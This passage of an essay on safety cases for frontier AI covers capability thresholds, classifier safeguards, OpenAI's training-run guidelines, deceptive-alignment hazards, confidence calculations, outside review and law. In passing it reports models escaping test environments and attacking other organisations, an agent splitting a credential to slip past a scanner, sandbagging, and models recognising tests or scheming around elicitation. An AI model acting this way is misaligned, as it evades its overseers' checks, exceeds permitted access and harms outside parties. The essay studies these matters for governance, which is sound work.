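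Testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are practical to run and should predict real ability. The template's proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a string of characters hidden in a practice system, and a program can mark them automatically. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Experiments are the best way to measure this, though volunteers may be less determined than criminals.

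The model then attempts the tasks alone, with hints from a tester, or as a person's assistant. The developer also has to show that the testers brought out the model's full ability and that the model didn't sandbag (deliberately do badly). In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that frontier models could sandbag.

Goemans and colleagues listed reasons to doubt most steps of their template. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, and a hostile state might have better training data than the evaluators. A developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market, however good its emergency plan. They did not claim that the template guarantees safety, and they thought a complete safety case for a frontier model was not yet feasible. They treated each claim as either true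 or false and left assigning probabilities to later work.

A developer can use the template only while its model keeps failing the tests. Once a model does well on them, the developer needs a different argument.

### What replaced inability

Anthropic reached that point in 2026. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model is far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a weakness). Anthropic also treats Mythos 5 as meeting its "CB-1" threshold, which covers help with making known chemical and biological weapons.

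In the governance framework it published in May, OpenAI (2026) sorts models into three tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and loss of control. In the middle tier for cyberattacks, a model removes obstacles that keep small organisations from attacking on a large scale. In the top tier, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. The biological and chemical tiers resemble Anthropic's thresholds, because the middle one covers helping novices create known threats and the top one includes helping experts create new ones. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but the framework doesn't name those models. This rule is demanding because a developer that can't show that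 a model lacks a capability has to act as if the model had it, even if nobody has seen the model do anything dangerous.

Anthropic now relies on safeguards for its strongest models. It sells the model behind Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers added. When the classifiers detect a request that involves hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests.

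This design still needs an inability argument, but it now concerns the older model. The developer has to show that the classifiers catch dangerous requests and that Opus 4.8 can't do unacceptable damage with the ones it receives. The test scores show that the classifiers catch requests like those in the tests, but a real attacker would disguise a request, perhaps by splitting the work into pieces that each look harmless. Another drawback is that people defending their own systems also get the weaker model.

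According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next version's system card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are again the same model with and without classifiers. Anthropic says they have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it has released.

Developers still use inability arguments for thresholds that models haven't reached. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of the "CB-2" threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thinks that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic has a stronger argument about automating AI research, because it writes that Claude Opus 5 isn't close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. For Claude Sonnet 5, it cited the model's worse performance than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of this ability.

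Such comparisons save work, but they depend on the earlier judgement being right. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by Opus 5 as very low, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating. After several incidents in hacking tests came to light, Anthropic became less certain, and when it released the 5.1 models it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anyone who had accepted the earlier comparison would need to ask whether the incidents also changed the rating for Opus 5.

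### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

The 2024 template was for decisions about release, but a model can do damage before then. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes, so a badly designed task can teach it to cheat.

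A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. The documents have to cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training.** People and programs review the training data, and developers adjust the graders. AI agents look for flawed tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Developers also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Engineers secure both the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model runs) and the research systems that host it, and testers keep trying to break out. OpenAI keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, in evaluations and in use by staff.
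- **Monitoring.** Monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the safety case, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

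The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers both in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run the problem affects. After a serious incident, researchers repeat parts of the training with selected changes to find the cause, and OpenAI then publishes its conclusions.

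The dissent report resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and the duty to respond makes it harder to ignore. The veto also helps, because a worried head of safety doesn't have to win a majority. But all these people work for the company that wants to finish the run. The monitors are also best at catching misbehaviour that somebody has already seen.

The guidelines came after OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had warned top executives about security months earlier. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Under the new guidelines, a dissent report with the same warning would require an answer.

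People also have to feel safe writing a dissent report. In October, after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, and Korbak was an author of the 2024 template. They were concerned that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account is one side of a dispute, but if their former colleagues are afraid, a dissent report may leave out the most serious objections.

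OpenAI calls these guidelines initial and expects them to change. It describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach beyond training. The company now reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

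### Policies, results and cases

Frontier developers publish a lot about safety, but little of it includes the explicit argument that a safety case needs.

Anthropic's policy came fairly close to requiring a safety case in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment to develop an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the version of the policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes a system card for each new model and regular Risk Reports that cover all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must discuss how it affects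 the previous Risk Report.

Google DeepMind has a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework and publishes model cards for particular models. In the 2025 version of its process, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve. The framework also provides for safety cases. Outsiders can therefore see who decides, but they would need to see the argument itself to judge whether the decision was good.

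| Document | What it contains | Is it a safety case? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | Test results and risk judgements for a new model | No, a report of results with conclusions |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | An overall assessment of the risk from all its models | Closer to one, since it has to weigh the evidence as a whole |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Thresholds and procedures | No, a policy that provides for safety cases |
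| Google DeepMind's model cards | Test results and descriptions of safeguards | No, a report of results |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Risk tiers and procedures | No, a policy that requires a written justification |

The justification OpenAI requires sounds much like a safety case. It has to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and identify the foreseeable conditions (defeaters) under which that explanation might stop being true.

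Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that developers should focus on collecting evidence and publish risk reports instead of safety cases, which he said have bad "epistemic effects". He has a point, since an author who must conclude that the model is safe will be tempted to interpret every result as support for that conclusion. But a report makes it easier to leave out the reasoning. A reader of a 200-page system card can learn which tests a model passed and failed without learning which result would have stopped the release.

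*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases. Even a complete set would be of limited use to the operator of the medicines assistant. OpenAI's framework, for instance, addresses severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people.

### The engineers' critique

Feakins and colleagues, who come from established safety engineering, object most strongly to safety arguments that start at release, in which a developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it may release the model. They point out that aerospace engineers rely on decisions made throughout development to make an aircraft safe, and that a lack of crashes during tests is only part of the evidence.

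For a language model, those decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build certain models at all. Some designs might perform better but reason in a form that people can't read, and Feakins and colleagues want managers to weigh that danger before anyone builds one. They also want evidence about the organisation. In a 2025 paper, Hilton and colleagues at UK AISI implied that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite may be true, since the people who build a powerful and opaque model have more opportunity to cause a catastrophe through carelessness.

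They also find mistakes in the diagrams. In the 2024 cyber template, evidence sits directly beneath the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. The notation lets authors omit obvious reasoning, but the reasoning omitted here is doubtful. The claim is that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk, while the evidence is that the developer will watch for them and respond. Connecting the two requires an argument that the response would come before serious harm. Goemans and colleagues knew about this problem, because they listed harm that happens too fast for the monitoring to catch as a defeater. Writing out the missing step would have shown that the claim depends on how quickly the developer responds.

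Feakins and colleagues make a less important complaint about a proposal to write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, but neither fact shows that pairing the two is a bad idea. OpenAI's dissent report does something similar. Feakins and colleagues have a stronger objection to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a company could then meet the standard without asking whether the argument fits its own model.

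A resignation at OpenAI gives the main criticism some support. An employee named Robinson left the company's safety staff in early October, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge.

### Arguing about two hazards through a model's life

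Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in Goal Structuring Notation. Their main claim is that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact in a stated operating context. They place two hazards beneath this claim and argue that the developer has sufficient controls for each during development, at release and afterwards.

One hazard is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The suggested evidence includes:

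- results showing that a training method made the model's written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reached its answers;
- studies of the model's internal workings that reveal how often it knew it was in a test;
- results from training the model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering;
- monitoring after release that picks out unfaithful reasoning in a sample of users' conversations.

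The other hazard is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Here the argument begins before training, when developers remove weapons information from the data. They can't remove all of it, so they train the model not to repeat what it learns anyway. At release, written rules for the model limit dangerous answers, and the evidence might be how many hours testers needed to get past the rules. Developers also check users' identities before giving them fuller access. After release, monitors look for dangerous answers that got through.

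This arrangement lets a reader see which protections remain if one measure fails. If an attacker gets past the rules, for example, the filtered training data may still limit what the model can tell them. It can also reveal side effects. Feakins and colleagues note that training a model on people's preferences may reduce dangerous answers but make it more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Somebody has to accept that extra risk, which a developer could easily overlook if it looked only at weapons tests.

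The sketch is unfinished as an argument, though. Its results are placeholders such as "X%", and it gives no threshold for "sufficient". If filtering the data cut dangerous answers by 90%, a reader would still need to know how many were left and how much harm they could do. The main claim is also limited to catastrophes, although Feakins and colleagues question whether a hazard should count only when the damage is that large. Much of their evidence still consists of test results, but these come from more stages of the model's life cycle.

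### The case for relying on tests

The best reply to the engineers is that their methods assume known failure modes and a settled design. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much more load a thicker wing spar will bear, and the industry has learned from decades of accidents how spars break. A developer who removes weapons information from the training data has to train the model and test it to find out what it can do.

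Goemans and colleagues make a version of this reply. They think the existing literature on safety cases is only a foundation and may not transfer well to frontier AI. Frontier models are opaque and open-ended, and they can act in a huge number of ways, so nobody can show that a list of dangers is complete. They call this perhaps the core challenge. Developers also change a model's tools and instructions after release and replace the whole model within months. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this, since they expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier models.

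The reply explains why a safety case must rely more on tests for a language model than for an aircraft, but it doesn't justify waiting until release to start the safety argument. OpenAI's models attacked other organisations during testing, so a safety case made at release, however good, would have come too late to prevent the attacks. OpenAI now wants a safety case before training continues, which accepts much of the engineers' point about timing.

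Evidence about design can't solve the problem of unknown dangers. A complete record of how OpenAI trained its long-running agent would probably not have revealed that the agent would split a login credential in two to get it past a scanner. Developers can, however, write down before each run what they expect every safety measure to achieve, and then publish the test results. If data filtering had its predicted effect on five models in a row, a reviewer would have some reason to believe the prediction for the sixth. The reviewer would have reason to give little weight to arguments from design if the predictions were usually wrong.

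## Reviewing a case and deciding whether to accept it

A finished assurance case goes to someone who must accept it or send it back. For the hypothetical medicines assistant, that is the medical director. She didn't write the case, can't repeat the tests, and may have only a week to read it. She should read it in an order that reveals the worst faults first, because some of them would make the rest of the document irrelevant.

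### An order of review

**Is the claim the right one?** The reviewer should ask whether she would release the assistant if the main claim were entirely true. She might not, because the claim covers last month's model, or assumes 10 million questions a month when the sales team expects 50 million. She can check this in an hour, and it matters because even good evidence for the wrong claim won't help her decide.

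**Does each step follow?** For each step in the argument, she supposes all the sub-claims are true and looks for a situation where the claim above them is still false. The outdated database entry was such a situation for the assistant's first list of causes. She doesn't need statistics for this, and a pharmacist who has seen how people misuse medicines may be better at it than an engineer.

The reviewer can't check all the evidence, so she should trace the two or three most important reports back to the original records to see whether they are sound. For example, she could read 50 answers that the grader passed. She should also ask which tests the operator ran but left out of the case.

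*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sorts the doubts that remain in a case by the risk they carry. Significant doubts are too serious to accept and have to be resolved. Minor doubts are acceptable individually but can add up. In the paper's example, ten warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but 100 would not be. Negligible doubts are acceptable even in large numbers. The operator should agree on limits for the number of acceptable doubts before counting them, or it will be tempted to set the limits just above the total.

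The case should name the person who decides whether to accept it, and that person should have the authority to refuse, as several senior leaders at OpenAI do for training runs. If the medical director's bonus depends on the release date, someone else should sign.

Besides accepting or rejecting the case outright, the reviewer could accept it for a tenth of the users, for every drug except methotrexate, or for three months.

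The evaluator should put her decision in writing. Slides from NCC Group (2024), the company that owns Adelard, describe a summary report in which the evaluator judges the system safe or unsafe based on the case and other documents. Barrett and colleagues give a longer version, called a sentencing statement. In it, the evaluator states that she understands the system and what depends on the decision, that she found a clear line of reasoning from evidence to claim, and that she actively looked for doubts. She also states what evidence could prove the case wrong. This last item is the most useful after release, because the people monitoring the assistant can use it to know what to look for.

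The people who present the case to the medical director can influence her by their choice of words. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of avoiding it, citing medical research in which patients were more willing to take a drug when told the chance of having no side effects. "Ten people a month will read a dangerous dose" describes the same limit as "99.9999% of answers are safe", and the medical director should see the first version.

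### Confidence in the argument

Suppose the medical director says she is 90% confident in the case. People can easily confuse that figure with the one in the claim. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and has been right about sun 19 times in 20, we can be 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% measures how reliable the forecaster is, and would do so even if the forecast itself contained a probability.

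The claim about the medicines assistant sets a limit of one dangerous answer in a million. The medical director's confidence is the probability she assigns to the claim being true. If the operator relaxed the limit to three in a million, the assistant would be just as dangerous, but the director should become more confident in the claim.

To calculate confidence in a whole argument, somebody assigns a probability to each component at the bottom and then combines the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried this on an expanded fragment of the 2024 template for cyberattacks. The fragment's claim is that a developer would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Each of these three sub-claims has its own evidence and a side claim, for example that a shutdown drill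 resembled a real emergency. A further side claim, that no time is lost between the stages, brings the total to seven components.

The product method combines the seven components by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct if the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where a component with 90% confidence has a doubt of 10%, and subtracts the total from 100%. This gives a lower limit on overall confidence that holds even if the components are related. With illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%, the product was 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the lower limit was zero.

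Barrett and colleagues then worked out how confident somebody would have to be in each component, *p*, to be 95% confident in the claim:

- Product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993
- Sum of doubts: 7(1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.993

Both methods require 99.3% confidence in every component, and this argument is only a small part of one safety case. An argument with 100 components would require about 99.95% confidence in each. It is hard to see how anyone could have that much confidence that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day.

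The methods also penalise careful authors. Every extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the total, so an author who states an assumption gets a lower score than one who leaves it hidden. Bloomfield and Rushby allowed assessors to compensate by adjusting the result by hand, but the result then depends on the assessor's opinion of how careful the author was.

Even 95% confidence may be too low, depending on what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest weighting the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong by their probabilities, as in the earlier estimate of 11 dangerous answers in a million when the medical director was 99% sure of the limit. At 95%, the estimate rises to about 51 in a million, nearly all of it from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. She would learn more by asking how bad the assistant could be in that event than by trying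 to raise her confidence to 96%.

### Independent lines of evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods, but they no longer recommend either for general use. They now think the calculation should depend on why a claim has several sub-claims. These results are all for three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Calculation | Confidence |
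|---|---|---|
| All three must hold, and they may be related | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All three must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate and equal share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| They cover the same concerns and overlap completely | The highest of the three | 90% |
| They cover the same concerns independently | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

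The same three numbers can therefore give anything from 55% to 99.7%. A reviewer who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the author chose the right row.

The last row shows why independent evidence is valuable. In another of their examples, engineers want to show that a program has no unreachable code. They are 95% confident from testing and 90% confident from a separate analysis of the code. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong 0.5% of the time (5% of 10%), so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

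Independence is hard to show, though. The medicines assistant's operator might combine an automated test with pharmacists' reviews of real conversations. If the pharmacists look up doses in the same database as the automated test, one wrong entry will cause errors in both. The operator would have to give the pharmacists another source before multiplying the doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the combined confidence of 99.5% by their confidence that the two methods are independent. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone, even though adding a second method shouldn't lower confidence. If independence is the only thing in doubt, the 95% from testing still holds even if the methods aren't independent, so a better estimate is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

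Bloomfield and Rushby agree with using the product method for the fragment about cyberattacks. Multiplying the probabilities is correct there because each stage depends on the one before and all of them have to succeed. Their new approach therefore doesn't make it easier to reach the 99.3% that Barrett and colleagues found so difficult.

A confidence figure can also be high when the test is poor. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example, with made-up probabilities, of a program whose developers are almost sure it is correct before they test it. Passing the tests makes it 99.49% likely that the program is correct, but an incorrect program would also pass 33% of the time, largely because the answers the testers check against may be wrong. Checking first that the specification is testable cuts that 33% to 13%, but raises the probability that the program is correct only to 99.85%. Because the final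 figure barely changes, the reviewer still has to ask how likely the same test result would be if the claim were false.

### Where the numbers come from

All these calculations start with somebody's estimates. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates more reproducible with the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. They used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in place of human experts and told each to play a role, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping early if they largely agreed.

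On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasters'. The researchers then asked the panel how likely it was that eight of the template's defeaters were real problems. It gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, which was that a model might scheme to get around the training that testers use to bring out its abilities. Across ten repeats, the answers typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

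This is a cheap way to get a second opinion, but the panel's 50 experts are copies that all learned from the same text, so they may agree because they share a mistake. The panel also gave seven quite different problems nearly the same probability, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish them very well.

Repeatable answers may also be wrong. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, point out that a technique that always gave a result of medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. In this review for NASA, they examined 12 ways of calculating confidence and found that nine could give implausible results. They had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

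In one example, there is good evidence for all 21 hazards, and the technique gives the safety claim a score of 0.80 out of 1. Replacing the evidence for one hazard with results suggesting that the hazard remained lowered the score only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad. Relabelling 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, then lowered the score to 0.08.

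In another example, the argument is that a system is safe because its developers eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. A third technique rated a hazard log as highly trustworthy although two incompetent engineers had written and checked it. They had worked independently and attended the training, which is what the questionnaire covered.

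Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on any of these techniques to decide which critical systems to use. They also worried that a precise number would win more trust than it deserved.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the problems in these examples because reviewers check the logic before anyone calculates a number. A failed test or an incomplete hazard list would stop the review at that point. This is a good defence of their method, but it also means that acceptance depends mostly on the logical review. Reviewers can then use the number to compare two versions of an argument or to find its weakest part, which is mainly how Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using it.

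Neither side has evidence that systems with higher confidence figures have fewer accidents. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking this, and checking whether different people get similar figures for the same argument. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

The medical director should therefore not accept or reject the case because of a confidence figure. If the operator gives her one, she can ask which component lowers it most and focus her review on that component.

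### Choosing which doubt to investigate first

Reviewers often find more doubts, or defeaters, than they can investigate at once. The claims above a defeater are unsupported until someone resolves it or accepts it as a residual doubt. The order in which reviewers investigate defeaters still matters, because finding a fatal problem early saves work on the rest.

Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that challenge a step in the reasoning, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument. They rank the others with a score:

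(probability that the doubt is justified + impact) / effort

The impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the doubt turned out to be mistaken. Each term can have a weight. In one example, one doubt is that new kinds of attack can go undetected for weeks. With a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, it scores 1.38. The other is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. With a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, it scores 0.85, so the team would investigate the undetected attacks first.

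Adding probability and impact can put trivial doubts first. Suppose the medicines assistant's reviewers have these two:

| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score by adding | Score by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report gives the wrong date for one test | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.09 |
| The test questions don't resemble real ones | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.19 |

The published formula ranks the wrong date first by a wide margin because it is probably a real error and takes no time to check. Multiplying probability by impact puts the test questions first, which is surely the right order. Giving impact a much larger weight would do the same, and Barrett and colleagues advise teams to test how much their choice of weights matters.

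The score also doesn't account for links between doubts. For example, if the operator is about to replace its test questions anyway, every doubt about the old ones can wait.

### Confirmation and paperwork

Some critics think problems start before the review, because the author of a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people given this task will look for evidence that supports the conclusion and overlook evidence against it. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe.

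The Nimrod Review of 2009, led by Haddon-Cave, described how writing the aircraft's safety case became a matter of filling in forms, because people assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe. The project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but its independence was of little use because, the review found, it approved the work without properly reading the reports it was supposed to check.

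Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry and wants AI developers to collect evidence and publish risk reports instead of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They think Greenblatt is repeating a criticism that safety engineers already make of cases written only to confirm a decision. Bowen and colleagues took British defence standards to mean that testing could stop once a developer had one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues similarly reply that military equipment projects have to keep reassessing safety until the equipment goes out of service.

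These replies show that the critics are describing safety cases done badly. But a company in a hurry will often do them badly, and since safety cases only work when done properly, the method needs some protection against poor use.

Barrett and colleagues propose that the people who write the case argue as strongly as they can that the system is safe, as a defence lawyer would, while challengers try to find faults, so that each side's bias balances the other's. The challengers come first from the team, then from elsewhere in the company and finally from outside. The comparison with a court is helpful but too generous to this process. A court has an independent judge and the prosecution can demand documents, whereas an outside challenger to an AI company usually sees only what the company chooses to show.

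A risk report wouldn't remove the bias either, because its author also works for the company and knows which conclusion the company wants. But the author could more easily write "we don't know" in a report that doesn't have to end in a claim of safety. The medical director could get much of the same benefit by telling the author in advance that a case for delaying the release is acceptable.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

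The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is thin. Offshore accidents fell after Britain introduced them, but the Piper Alpha inquiry was influencing companies at the same time, and there was no similar group of platforms without safety cases for comparison.

Graydon and Holloway note that accidents are rare and safety arguments are mostly confidential, so researchers would struggle to compare the quality of the arguments with what happened later. Some individual cases are encouraging. For example, Barrett and colleagues report that outside reviewers of a missile defence system found it could launch a missile by accident. One person involved thought this was partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. But this example supports outside review more than it supports any particular kind of document.

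There is no accident record for AI that would show whether developers with safety cases have fewer accidents. A more modest reason to require a safety case is that a written argument gives reviewers specific statements to challenge. This is a good reason, provided that someone does challenge them.

### What outside reviewers can see

An outside reviewer needs access to the model, information about how the company built and tested it, and enough time. Companies have some reason to limit all three, because access can help competitors or thieves. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, and that insurers have no trusted outside assessment for pricing catastrophic risks. It argues that there are enough skilled people elsewhere, but no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation.

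The Frontier Model Forum takes the industry's view that outside assessments can add to internal safety work but can't replace it. That is reasonable, since a company's own staff know the system best. Their knowledge is also a good reason to let outsiders interview them as well as test the model.

If evaluators send their questions to a company's model, the company can read them and might train a later model on them. If the company gives the evaluators the model instead, somebody might copy it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both problems, which Google tried with several outside organisations on a Gemini Flash Lite model. The model answered the questions inside a secure part of a computer, where the evaluators, who included Singapore's AI Safety Institute, couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers it learned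 in training) and Google couldn't see the questions.

The method protects the questions well, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the pilot could not verify everything and that its participants still had to trust Google for part of the process. The test ran on Google's own cloud service. Google also can't point out badly written questions if it never sees them, so the evaluators need somebody else to check them.

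The reviewer also has to know that the tested system is the one people use. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wrote in *Safety cases we can check together* in August 2026 that outsiders currently can't confirm this, or confirm that a published test transcript is complete. A model can change while its name stays the same. Tang proposes three steps:

1. The company publishes a digital fingerprint with each version of the model, and runs the model in a way that lets others repeat its outputs exactly.
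2. It runs the published safety tests in secure hardware that records the complete transcripts.
3. It deposits an identical copy of the model, to be released at a time agreed in advance, so that people can check the fingerprint and the transcripts later.

The second step would make it hard to delete an embarrassing answer from a transcript. It wouldn't stop a company from running the tests five times in private and recording only the sixth run, so the reviewer should also ask about earlier runs. The third step depends on the timing of the release. Tang suggests waiting until public models are at least as capable in every area of risk, which protects the public but could mean the check comes too late to influence any decision.

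A fingerprint of the model covers only part of a product. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about the audit organisation AVERI, gives the example of an auditor who treats a model with one set of instructions as representative of the system in use. The medicines assistant's operator could make it dangerous in an afternoon by changing its instructions, even if the model had been tested well. The assistant's test records should therefore also include fingerprints of the instructions, the database and the checking program.

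Companies also usually arrange their own evaluations. In October 2026 the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad asked whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*). To judge this for any company, a reviewer can ask who chose the evaluators, whether the company could replace them after a bad result, who decided what they could test, and whether they can publish without permission. Even an honest evaluation can mislead if the company excluded the most worrying model or tool.

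*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes a dilemma for a reviewer who has to score a developer that refuses access. If the reviewer makes a best guess, a developer with something to hide benefits from hiding it. If the reviewer lowers the score because of the refusal, the score no longer reflects the reviewer's real opinion, and the developer can dismiss it as uninformed. When the rating site AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security score because Google disclosed so little, some Google DeepMind staff thought the site less credible. A reviewer could avoid this problem by publishing two results, one based on what the developer has shown and one giving the reviewer's best guess.

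Governments can demand more than private reviewers can, but they don't always publish what they find. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an American executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* calls for a public set of government evaluations alongside the classified ones. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, considers building public trust the main purpose of evaluating models, and objected that the government's approach fails to do this. A secret evaluation is almost no help to the medical director, because she can't tell whether it covered anything relevant to medicines.

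### What the law requires

Britain's offshore rules prevent an installation from operating until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The main laws on frontier AI have no equivalent requirement.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require a safety case or an outside audit.

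*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own practices because AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be wrong. Companies disclose the evidence behind their practices, and government bodies check what they say. The report describes the law as a first step and says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail matters because a vague framework would be easy to follow and a reviewer would learn very little from it.

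California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after leaving OpenAI, discussed weaknesses in the California and New York laws in an interview with *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). AVERI wants auditors to examine whole companies instead of individual models. This would help auditors catch faults that a test of the model alone could miss, such as a safety filter that staff have switched off.

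The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks they find. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice must also write a justification of a model's risks, much like the one OpenAI's governance framework requires. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a safety case.

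The high-risk rules cover listed uses, such as hiring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers will have to manage risks, test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, and keep technical documentation. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

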